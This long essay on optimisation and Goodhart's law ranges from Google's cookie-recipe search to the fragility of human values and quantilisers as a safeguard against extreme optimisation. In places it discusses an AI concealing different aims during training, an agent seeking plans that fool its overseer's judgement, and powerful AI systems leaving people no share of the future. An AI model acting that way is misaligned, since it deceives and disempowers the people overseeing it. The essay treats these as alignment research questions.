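An option is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every other. It is unbeaten, or what economists call maximal, if no other option is better. Every unbeaten option is also best if the ordering is total, but a partial ordering leaves some meals unranked against each other, so several may be unbeaten without any being best.

Any finite list of meals has at least one that no other meal on it beats. Someone can find one by starting with any meal and switching to a better one until there is none. The search must end because the list is finite and consistency prevents it from returning to an earlier meal. Someone who starts with a different meal may end at a different unbeaten one.

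A longer search usually leaves more unbeaten meals. Suppose each meal gets independent random scores on a set of standards, and one meal beats another only if it scores higher on every standard. The average number of unbeaten meals is then as follows.

| Meals considered | Two standards | Three standards | Four standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 29 | 76 |
| 1 million | 14 | 104 | 509 |

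With four standards, about 500 of a million candidates remain on the shortlist. The search still eliminates 99.95 per cent of the candidates, but it does not converge on a single winner. The shortlist is shorter when the standards are positively correlated.

A meal can also be unbeaten because it scores highest by one standard, even if it is terrible by all the others. Suppose a third friend proposes 200 courses of unfamiliar food over two days, which scores 10 for novelty and 1 for comfort. Nothing beats this meal, because nothing else is as novel, yet it is less comforting than cold pizza. The chooser can rule out such meals by also requiring that a meal be better than the pizza by every standard. The tasting menu and the stew both meet this requirement.

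### Google's chocolate chip cookies

In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues (2017) at Google used a program called Vizier to search for the best chocolate chip cookie recipe. Vizier builds a statistical model that predicts the rating of any recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then proposes the recipe with the largest expected improvement, people bake and rate it, and the program updates the model.

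The first 90 recipes were baked in small batches at Google's Pittsburgh office. Volunteers ate a control cookie first and rated the experimental ones against it, eventually on a seven-point scale. Each tasting produced about 31 forms, and the typical taster ate 13 half-cookies. Another 54 recipes were served in the canteens at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, in batches of around 1,000 cookies. People there took a cookie with lunch, without a control cookie, and could rate it on a tablet near the exit, on a scale from "Unpleasant" to "Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had". The top recipe averaged 5.4 out of 7.

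For each place, the researchers published both the recipe the final model predicted would be best and the one rated highest. All four recipes use 167 grams of flour.

| Recipe | Sugar | Cayenne pepper | Chocolate | Butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, predicted best | 262 g | 1/4 tsp | 186 g dark | 132 g |
| Pittsburgh, highest rated | 108 g | 1/4 tsp | 196 g dark | 129 g |
| California, predicted best | 90 g | almost none | 259 g dark | 136 g |
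| California, highest rated | 127 g | 1/8 tsp | 245 g milk | 81 g |

The researchers report that the Californian cookies had much less sugar. This is true of the predicted recipes, but the highest-rated Californian cookie had more sugar than the highest-rated one from Pittsburgh. The predicted Californian recipe had 90 grams of sugar, which was also the lowest amount the program could propose there. The difference in cayenne pepper is more consistent, since both Pittsburgh recipes have at least twice as much as either Californian one.

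Even that difference may not reflect different tastes. The Californian bakers refrigerated the dough overnight, and chefs there could edit or veto recipes before serving them. The researchers had also halved the maximum amount of cayenne. Colleagues at an afternoon tasting may enjoy a peppery cookie more than people who pick one up as an ordinary dessert. The researchers acknowledge that the baking methods and the social setting could explain the results, but they conclude that such recipes can be tailored to a city or a company.

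The optimisation seems to have worked. By the program's own model, the best predicted recipe in California was 1.8 standard deviations better than a random recipe from the permitted range. In the last Pittsburgh study the figure was 1.6, though this may overstate the improvement, because random recipes with a lot of cayenne can be awful.

Many of the Pittsburgh tasters liked the cayenne, but by no means all, and the researchers describe aiming for the highest average score as a clear limitation. Suppose 60 of 100 tasters give a spiced cookie 7 and the other 40 give it 3, while all 100 give a plain cookie 5. The spiced cookie has the higher average, 5.4 to 5, but the plain one is the better choice if the aim is to leave nobody with a cookie they dislike.

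The team also stopped refining the first set of ingredients before finding the exact optimum and added new ingredients instead. Extra precision seemed unhelpful because the ideal amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were. *The makings of a smart cookie* (Golovin, 2017) describes a later version, in which a Google chef and a Pittsburgh baker used the program to develop a chocolate chip cookie with cardamom over 59 test batches. By then the project had produced several "best" cookies, each the answer to a narrower question than the friends' one. Vizier could compare cookies because the researchers had fixed the kind of food and the rating scale in advance, but the ratings don't show whether a perfect cookie is better than a perfect stew.

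### Food made for the camera

Some attempts at a superb meal fail for the simpler reason that the cook optimises appearance, a proxy that leaves out taste. John Wentworth points out in *Why Agent Foundations?* that food that looks good usually is good, but that people who try very hard to make it look good produce "instagram food". An example is a milkshake or burger arranged like a bouquet of flowers, which is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. The good is definite enough in this case that lovers of stew and lovers of tasting menus would agree that the meal had failed.

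*Don't want Goodhart?*, a post on the same forum, concludes that people who care about taste should include it in the goal. A reader replied that Instagram can't measure taste or nutrition, so a competition held there can't select for them. Adding variables helps when somebody can measure them, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the stew and the menu, because the comparison already included their novelty and comfort.

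Wentworth believes that people can sometimes avoid Goodhart's law by finding a concept's "True Name", a mathematical definition that holds up under any amount of optimisation. Suppose engineers want a device to leak no secrets through its radio signals. If they ensure that the signals and the secrets share no mutual information, an adversary has no statistical pattern to exploit. Ensuring only that the two are uncorrelated is not enough, because a clever adversary may find a subtler pattern.

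Wentworth adds that an inexact proxy can still be safe if it is never far wrong. If the proxy is always within *ε* of the true value, the option that maximises it is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, because at worst the proxy is *ε* too high for the chosen option and *ε* too low for the best. A proxy that causes a serious failure must therefore be badly wrong somewhere.

Both ideas assume that there is a true value to define or approximate, and Wentworth looks for a True Name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists". In a discussion of the essay, Steiner doubted that it does. Even the line people draw between their real values and their biases is messy, and Steiner thought that looking for a single correct account would lead researchers to try to eliminate an unavoidable ambiguity. Wentworth, who had once wrongly believed that biology was inherently messy, answered that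 every subject looks messy before somebody finds the right concepts. That is a fair warning against giving up early, but success in biology shows only that some subjects that look messy have an underlying order. The small-improvement argument gives a specific reason to doubt that preferences between meals have one.

### Goodhart's law without true values

The usual statement of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with a true good, so it needs revising if people have no single set of true values. In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner calls this version "Absolute Goodhart" and replaces it with "Relative Goodhart". Under Relative Goodhart, a world made extremely good on one reading of human values is often bad on other readings. The readings are compared only with each other, so none of them has to be the true one.

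Steiner uses "reading" to mean a model of a person that attributes preferences to them. Several models can fit the same behaviour. A reluctant addict can be modelled as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and both models can fit everything the addict has done and will do. Models can also describe life at different scales. "I like dancing" is about how to spend an evening, while "I like the taste of sugar" is about a sensation lasting a few seconds. A system that acted only on the second might keep someone at home eating sugar for ever.

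The conclusions about familiar cases of Goodhart's law do not change. Steiner discusses trainers who gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. In every sensible model of the trainers, they want a clean pool, so it does not matter whether we call that their true goal or the goal common to all these models.

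The versions differ when the models disagree, and Steiner's example is again an optimal meal. Nine out of ten models of a person's food preferences might rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, while the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The meal's average rating is then 101.8, far above that of a stew that all ten models rate at 8. If exactly one model were true, and each were equally likely to be that one, it would be right to average the ratings and choose the strange meal. Steiner thinks that all ten are rough descriptions of one person, so the chooser may give more weight to the pessimistic ones. The median, for instance, favours the stew by 8 to 2.

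Someone who believes in true values could reach the same conclusion. A rating of 1,000 out of 10 suggests that the tenth model has gone wrong, and a Bayesian who allowed for such errors would discount it heavily, as with the charity whose estimate was absurdly high. The two positions differ only if the score passes every check for error, in which case a believer in true values should take the gamble and Steiner still would not.

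In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last part of the series, Steiner adds that the idea of having preferences stops making sense in the strange situations where models of our preferences disagree, and that no indescribable paradise is hidden there. This describes the two-day meal of 200 courses better than it describes the stew or the tasting menu. The two standards also rank the stew and the tasting menu differently, but both meals are better than cold pizza on either standard, so choosing by either one does no harm. Disagreement between standards becomes dangerous when the option that one standard ranks highest is worse, by another, than what the person already has.

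One reader objected that the series shows only that people's true values are hard to infer, and that people could still have them. The reader added that if they don't, the problem is at least different and possibly worse, since according to the standard arguments, problems arise even in the easier case where a true standard exists. Steiner replied that the main target was the assumption that people have a utility function against which to check an AI system's results, and that the hard part was describing failure without one.

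Relative Goodhart requires putting the scores from a model of evenings and a model of sensations on a common scale, which Steiner lists among the unsolved problems. Caution where the models disagree can also mean rejecting good options. Another reader pointed out that sometimes every available option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. For example, the first person to be offered a 30-course tasting menu had no record of enjoying one, so a sufficiently cautious adviser would have recommended the pizza instead.

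## Choosing the best possible world

Utilitarianism requires people to produce as much well-being as possible, religious moralities require them to obey God, and deontology requires them to follow moral rules. All three imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander argues that they agree partly because of how people choose moral theories. People find a theory plausible if it fits the familiar cases on which nearly everyone agrees, so the plausible theories all agree about those cases. But they lead to different worlds when taken to the limit. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the religious believer spends all day singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone, and the deontologist becomes a libertarian.

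Somebody who picks the stew over the tasting menu still gets a good dinner, but a wrong choice of world could be far worse. If two measures have a correlation of 0.7, their scatter plot is roughly an ellipse, and the highest scorer on one is usually well above average on the other. Alexander doubts that an ellipse still describes the choice between worlds. A religious believer, for example, would see a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not a close second. Alexander compares moral theories to the railway lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Passengers don't need to know which line they are on between Balboa Park and West Oakland, where the lines share a track, but after that the lines run to opposite ends of the map.

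*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) offers an explanation of why different theories of the good agree over some range. It considers three accounts of what makes a life go well: pleasure, getting what one wants, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present all three imply much the same policies, because money, education and health help people to get any of these things. A civilisation that could design its own members could separate these goods, for instance by creating beings that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friends. If this is right, the theories agree mainly about means. Better health improves a poor world by almost any theory, but once a world uses all its resources, devoting more of them to what one theory values leaves less for what the others value.

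The conflict also arises within one person. Alexander wants to satisfy all his moral systems at once, so every option past the point where they diverge seems repugnant to him. For example, when creating and destroying people becomes easy, one version of utilitarianism recommends as many births as possible and another recommends none, and he finds both awful. One reader objected that someone with no definite moral system should be indifferent between such worlds, so the disgust must come from a system the person does have. Another answered that an instinctive reaction is not yet a moral judgement. A person can recoil from two worlds and still, after careful thought, have no view about which is worse.

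Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what humans mean by it. If moral facts exist independently of us, at most one of the conflicting theories is right about the best world, and the others are faulty proxies for those facts.

### The argument that value is fragile

If theories that agree about nearly everything can recommend such different worlds, a small mistake about what matters might ruin a world that somebody optimised hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay about minds powerful enough to shape the whole future. If things go well, he expects the future to contain strange beings with pursuits that nobody alive today could understand. But he thinks a future shaped by goals that do not inherit human morality in detail would be dull and almost worthless.

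Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, would give itself those feelings and do nothing else. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure this case is possible. He adds that some omissions would do less damage, but any one of several others would be enough to make the future worthless.

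In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind such examples. The closest he finds relies on extremal Goodhart, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Across familiar outcomes, slightly wrong values correlate with the true ones.
2. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of outcomes and picks the one that its own values rank highest.
3. Across that larger range, the correlation breaks down.
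4. The winner's score therefore gives no information about its true value, which we should expect to equal that of an outcome picked at random.
5. An outcome picked at random, meaning some random arrangement of matter and energy, is worth almost nothing.
6. So extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values will probably produce a world worth almost nothing.

Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for a closely related danger that combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. An optimiser with a slightly wrong definition of a good world tends to choose a world that the definition overrates, and the more worlds it can reach, the more overrated its choice can be. Better information about the world helps the optimiser identify which world its definition ranks highest, but does not correct the definition.

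The fifth step depends on whose values are true. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might be content with lifeless matter. But most people would accept this step, and the argument's main weakness is the third step.

### Why should the correlation vanish?

Carlsmith says that defenders of the argument need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down. It does not always break down. For example, if the measure and the true value follow correlated bell curves, average true value keeps rising however hard anyone searches for a higher score.

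A reader of *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a general reason to expect a breakdown. Two quantities usually don't correlate unless something makes them, so a correlation in familiar circumstances is not by itself a reason to expect one in very unfamiliar circumstances. For example, nothing seems to tie a country's economic output to its people's flourishing at every possible extreme. The laws of physics do tie an object's mass to the number of protons and neutrons in it, so somebody could increase the mass enormously before the relationship failed, perhaps because the object became a black hole. Other connections are logical. If the well-being of the worst-off person rises without limit, so must average well-being.

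Slightly wrong values don't fit the first example very well, because they share most of their content with the true ones. The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines still cares about pleasure, love and discovery. Suppose that a world's true value depends on five ingredients, and that in a random world each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An optimiser raises four of them to 1 and ignores the fifth. The table shows the expected true value under four ways of combining the ingredients.

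| True value is the | Random world | Fifth ingredient left alone | Fifth ingredient driven to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Highest of the five | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product of the five | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |

According to the fourth step of the argument, an optimised world will be worth as much as a random one. This isn't true of any case in the table, though when value is a product, the difference between 0.03 and 0 hardly matters. If the optimiser leaves the fifth ingredient alone, the shared ingredients make the optimised world much better than a random one. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only in the bottom two rows of the last column, where value requires every ingredient and the optimiser destroys the one it ignores.

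Competition for resources is a reason to expect this destruction, as it was for the features that a publication count omits. The argument is therefore stronger if it relies on that competition rather than on a vanishing correlation. We must then also assume that the missing ingredient uses resources the optimiser wants, and that no amount of the other ingredients can make up for its loss. Both assumptions are plausible for consciousness. The second is less obvious for boredom, since an eternity of one perfect experience may still be worth something.

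Armstrong raises a different puzzle, about why errors should be harmful at all. Suppose the proxy *M* and the true good *G* both start at 10, and pushing *M* up to 100 lowers *G* to 5. A third quantity, *G*′ = 2*M* − *G*, also starts at 10 but rises to 195. A person whose true good was *G*′ would have a "reverse Goodhart problem", in which the true good rises even more than the proxy. Since *G* and *G*′ are each easy to define from the other, we need some reason to expect human values to behave like *G*.

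Several readers found *G*′ contrived. If *M* is economic output and *G* is human flourishing, *G*′ is twice output minus flourishing, which nobody wants, and it correlates with output only because output is part of it. Armstrong accepts that human values probably behave like *G*, but thinks that conclusion has to rest on something we know about them. The table suggests one possibility, which is that value requires all of its ingredients. Such a good is easy to damage, whereas most simple proxies would serve value well if it depended only on the highest of several ingredients.

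*All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, shows that a proxy's being imperfect is not in itself a reason to stop optimising it. If an optimiser knows only that its proxy is imperfect, and each possible error is as likely as its mirror image, then pushing *M* to 100 is as likely to produce a true good of 195 as of 5. The average is 100, so maximising the proxy is still the best plan. If the optimiser also knows that maximising *M* would leave things worse than doing nothing, it can rule out the 195 and has a reason to choose something else. One reader doubted that this fact would help much, because the optimiser could switch to another extreme outcome that scored nearly as high and that it knew nothing about.

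### Learned values that are close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole component of human values rather than getting it slightly wrong. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose does not look human, yet a neural network trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after networks had begun to learn such things from examples.

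Grace also asks what a catastrophic small error would look like, and finds it hard to believe that a future would be a disaster because the system in charge valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. Grace accepts that the error could be larger, since the system may learn the wrong pattern from a finite set of training examples, or may have quite different aims and conceal them during training.

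Much of this disagreement is about the word "slightly". Two sets of values can be close because they assign nearly the same value to every possible world. Optimising for one then loses little as judged by the other, as with Wentworth's proxy that is never far wrong. Values can also be close in a second sense, when their definitions look alike and agree about ordinary cases. Yudkowsky means the second sense. Carlsmith quotes him as imagining an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and predicting that its results would quickly lose value as the definition mutated. Grace's example of satisfaction and joy fits the first sense, and there Grace seems clearly right.

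The faces don't show that learned values would be close in the first sense. A network that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an optimiser would look for whatever image scores highest as a face. For example, the longer strings of text that reward models scored highest were often ungrammatical. Training on more examples should reduce such errors within the range the examples cover, but it gives less assurance about worlds unlike the examples, which a powerful optimiser might choose.

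### Values that steer without being maximised

An agent may not need to look for the highest-scoring world. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that values influence decisions but are not scores to maximise. In certain situations, someone who values sweets tends to pick them up, buy them, think about them or salivate at the word. Removing one of these tendencies, such as the salivating, would hardly change how much the person values sweets. Similarly, if one pupil cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school.

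Turner imagines two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. The second child has a reason to find plans that fool her, and she can control him only if she correctly judges every plan he can think of. The first child has no such reason, because fooling somebody is not hard work. Likewise, an AI system that wanted to make diamonds would predict that looking for plans that confuse its own idea of a diamond would produce fewer diamonds. It would therefore avoid such plans, and the optimiser's curse would cause only occasional, modest mistakes.

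This is a good account of why people with imperfect values don't usually go to absurd extremes. But the diamond-maker protects its own idea of a diamond, which may not be ours. If it has learned to count some kind of glass as diamond, it would see a universe full of glass as a success, and self-examination would give it no reason to stop. Turner grants that a superintelligent system devoted to the wrong thing would be deadly.

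The distinction between steering and maximising is also less sharp than it sounds. In Turner's preliminary sketch, a diamond-making program starts with an empty plan and accepts changes that increase the predicted number of diamonds. If it did this for long enough, it would be searching for a high score. It might search only among sensible plans, as people mostly do, so the danger depends on how far the search goes and what kinds of plan it considers.

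### Would other people's values fail too?

The argument for fragility applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends accept futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, including endless repetition of a perfect experience and life in a machine that provides pleasant illusions. If these friends would still accept such futures after careful reflection, they are by Yudkowsky's standard about as dangerous as the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

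People who are alike in most other ways can still want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, often think and write much like negative utilitarians, but at the limit classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one. The classical utilitarians might then disagree about exactly what the best pleasure is. Carlsmith follows this reasoning until nobody can trust even their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

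One response is to predict that people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt it in the case of AI. False beliefs tend to get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects values that are consistent and merely different from ours. Carlsmith notes that this is equally true of people.

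Carlsmith expects that many people would make a far better future than one of paperclips. The comparison shows that the argument for fragility would wrongly imply that nearly everyone is a paperclip maximiser, unless something distinguishes the differences between humans from the differences between people and AI. Grace similarly argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, and that even one person might end up in different parts of that region depending on how their reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside the region would then be no worse, on average, than leaving it to another human.

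Grace's comparison is reassuring only if leaving the future to another human being would be acceptable. Our experience of other people is limited evidence on this question, because none of them has ever been able to rearrange the universe. Carlsmith says that people live together partly by never having to find out what others would do with unlimited power. The problem is therefore as much about how power is distributed as about what anyone values.

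A reader of Carlsmith's essay warned against taking this too far. If adding beings with different values always made the world worse for those already there, population growth would be bad for everyone alive. But few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader made an exception for newcomers who are warlike or who form a natural alliance against everyone else.

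### How rare is a mostly great future?

The argument for fragility concerns an optimiser with the wrong values. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, ask how good the future would be if humanity survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to produce the best outcome. They call a future "best feasible" if it is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give such a future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. On this scale, a "eutopia" is above 0.9 and a "mostly great" future is above 0.5.

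The numbers are defined in terms of gambles. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. So if a pleasant future falls short of mostly great, it would be right to risk everyone's life on a coin toss for the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but conclude that most plausible moral views imply it for many futures that sound wonderful.

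Their test case is "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in and around the solar system. They are extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is flourishing and animals hardly suffer. Such a world could still contain a serious moral flaw that none of its inhabitants noticed:

- It may be much too small, if more happy lives make the world better, because the accessible universe has room for vastly more of them.
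- It may mistreat conscious computer programs, or give them so many rights that they outvote everyone else.
- It may aim at the wrong kind of well-being.
- It may have settled other star systems that it should have left alone, or left alone star systems that it should have settled.

Often no choice is safe on every view. Somebody who wants to preserve the cosmos as wilderness and somebody who wants to fill it with happy lives will each see the other's best outcome as the loss of almost everything of value. Large flaws seem easy to miss, since many societies practised slavery without most people recognising it as wrong. The present world is also a catastrophe on many moral views, for different reasons such as abortion, factory farming or the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases.

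Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying the factors that make a future good to show how a single flaw could do so much damage. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Their average is at least 0.5 in half of futures, but their product is at least 0.5 in only about 1 in 1,300. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.82 but a product of 0.1. Even a future that scores 0.8 on every factor has a product of only 0.33.

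The official definition of mostly great sets a slightly lower bar. The product at the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, so a mostly great future needs only half that, 0.32, which about one future in 160 achieves. That is still below the 1 per cent threshold that Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest for a "fussy" moral view, one that counts only a narrow range of futures as mostly great.

These figures depend heavily on the five factors being independent. If they all rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society would get everything right and a foolish one everything wrong, the product would reach one half 13 per cent of the time. The figures also assume that nobody tries to improve the outcome. If people could make ten independent attempts at each factor and keep the best, the product would reach one half 82 per cent of the time. The model therefore describes what share of possible outcomes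 would reach one half, but not how likely people are to achieve one of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same distinction with the analogy of an island that is small and hard to see, but that a ship with good navigation can still reach.

Multiplication is the more doubtful assumption. It implies that a world with no diversity is as bad as extinction, however happy and free its people are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it with wealth, which seems to depend on a product of many advantages, and with the life of a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain. Pain can ruin much of a good life, but most people in that position would not consider their lives worthless. A formula between an average and a product, in which one failure removes much of a world's value but not all of it, would make mostly great futures more common.

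### Values that saturate

A person who wants one good meal has no use for a million. If the value of the future levelled off in the same way, a civilisation could get close to the maximum with a small share of the available resources and lose little by wasting the rest. "Make at least one paperclip" is a much safer goal than "make as many paperclips as possible".

Without such a limit, very few possible futures are close to the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the part of the universe we could affect contains 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A near-best future would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and the best uses may be much better than the good ones. As evidence, they cite a preliminary survey in which more than half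 the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such reports are weak evidence about all possible minds, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty alone about how good the best uses could be has a similar effect on the expected figures.

They then argue that an upper limit on value helps less than one would expect. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice this view is much like one with no limit. Mostly great futures are easy to reach only if the limit applies to what humanity adds and is fairly low.

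Even then, the result depends on how bad things, such as suffering, count on this view. Suppose each additional unit of good covers half the remaining distance to a limit of 1, so that one unit is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.75. One future contains ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and none of bad. If we apply the rule to good and bad separately and then subtract, the first future is worth 0.50 and the second 0.97. If we subtract first and apply the rule to the difference, the first is worth 0.998 and the second still 0.97.

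The separate method makes the view fussy about bad things. If one star system like common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to the upper limit, then one star system's worth of equally bad things cancels more than half of the attainable value, even in a civilisation that fills the accessible universe with good things.

The combined method is more forgiving. However, it counts a future with a million galaxies of happiness, a million galaxies of equal misery and one additional happy star system as mostly great, and the same future without that star system as no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this implausible. They add that views of this kind may imply that extinction is preferable if they place no lower limit on how bad things can get.

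This is a serious but not decisive problem for the combined method, since every view they discuss has some strange implication. On the unlimited view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that harder to accept than the case of the million galaxies.

The choice of view also affects which risks are worth taking. A cautious plan might offer a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan might offer a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. With Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values, the plans have the following expected worth.

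| Moral view | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the rows, because each view's scale is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several ways of putting the views on a common scale, and which plan is better depends on the method.

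If only some values have limits, the hardest decisions may still depend on the values without them. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people's selfish desires would saturate, leaving most of the universe for their more impartial aims. But if those impartial aims have no limit, they determine how nearly all the resources are used, and small differences between them matter as much as before. Carlsmith also asks why developers couldn't build AI systems with values that saturate, if saturation solves the problem for humans.

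### Dividing the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that society could still reach a narrow target. People might converge on the right view. If they don't, those who hold it might still get most of what they want by trading with everyone else.

How well a bargain works depends on what the parties want. If one group's values saturate after a single galaxy and the other's never do, the first can take one galaxy and leave the rest of the 20 billion to the second, and both are almost fully satisfied. If neither group's values saturate and the two have equal power, an even split gives each half of what it wanted, which is right at the threshold for a mostly great outcome. With three such groups, each gets only a third, which is below that threshold.

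The parties may do better by combining their aims than by dividing the territory. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A universe of red cubes would satisfy both, unless they ran short of energy and had to choose between painting things red and cutting them into cubes. Two equally powerful groups should prefer a mixed use of resources to an even split if the mixed use gives each group more than half the value it would get from devoting everything to its favourite use. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the best uses are far better than the rest, such mixtures are harder to find.

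Bargains are hardest when one side abhors what the other considers ideal. If two groups split the universe evenly and one fills its half with euphoric nervous tissue, a religious group that regards this as an abomination does not get half of what it wants. It may prefer that nobody had settled the universe at all. Besides a share of the galaxies, it would need an agreement about what the other side must never do.

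Each side must also have something to offer or withhold. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to become so much more powerful than people that people would have almost nothing to trade. The systems might then reach a good compromise among themselves that gave people no share.

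## Proposals for stopping short of the extreme

People who disagree about the best possible world can still agree that many smaller improvements are worth making. Similarly, a proxy that fails at the extreme may be a good guide for most of the way there. Researchers have proposed several ways to get some of the benefit of a proxy without maximising it. Some help only when the proxy is a faulty measure of a definite good, while others also help when the good itself is underdetermined.

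### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. In Taylor's example, an AI system has to make money on the stock market, and its goal does not mention market crashes. A system that maximised its profit might choose a plan that happened to cause a crash.

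The designer first needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some ordinary way of choosing. For the stock market, it might describe how human traders choose their plans. The quantiliser keeps the plans with the highest proxy scores, up to the point where their base probabilities add up to a fraction *q*. It then picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. With *q* = 1 per cent, it behaves like an ordinary trader on the occasions when the trader's plan scores in the top 1 per cent.

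The guarantee follows from how the probabilities change. The plans that the quantiliser keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it must multiply each of their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. Every other plan gets a probability of zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If each plan has some cost, which may be zero but not negative, then

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

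Suppose ordinary traders would cause a crash with one plan in a million. A quantiliser with *q* = 1 per cent would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 times, and would do so that often only if every plan that leads to a crash is in the top 1 per cent. The designer doesn't need to know which plans lead to crashes, or even to have thought of crashes.

Best-of-100 sampling gives the same guarantee, because a plan can win only if it is among the 100 drawn. A limit on KL divergence protects much less against a rare disaster. Another selection rule with the same divergence from the base distribution as this quantiliser could cause the one-in-a-million crash 38 per cent of the time.

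A smaller *q* brings better results on average but allows more risk. The next table assumes that, disasters aside, the proxy and the true good follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7.

| Fraction *q* | Expected true good (standard deviations above average) | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.87 | 1 in 10,000 |
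| 0.1% | 2.36 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.77 | 1 in 100 |

Each row multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less true good than the row before. *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, suggests that designers set the percentage according to how much risk they will tolerate. A quantiliser can also do better than a maximiser when there is no disaster to avoid. In the example with 1,000 charities, a donor who picks at random from the top 7 per cent gets a charity worth 9.4 on average, while one who takes the top charity gets about 5.5.

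The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary traders caused a crash with one plan in 50, multiplying by 100 would give a limit above certainty, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. The technical post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe. It argues that people who write a reward may forget some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The reward then covers the common mistakes, and the factor of 1/*q* limits the rare ones. This approach is reasonable for a familiar task but less help with one like curing cancer, where so few of the plans people now come up with would work that the top 1 per cent might not contain one.

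The guarantee also depends on the proxy leaving out only harms. If the proxy also leaves out large benefits, the quantiliser may lose them by never choosing the plans that bring them, and nothing limits that loss. In that case, only copying the base distribution exactly is certain to do as well as ordinary behaviour.

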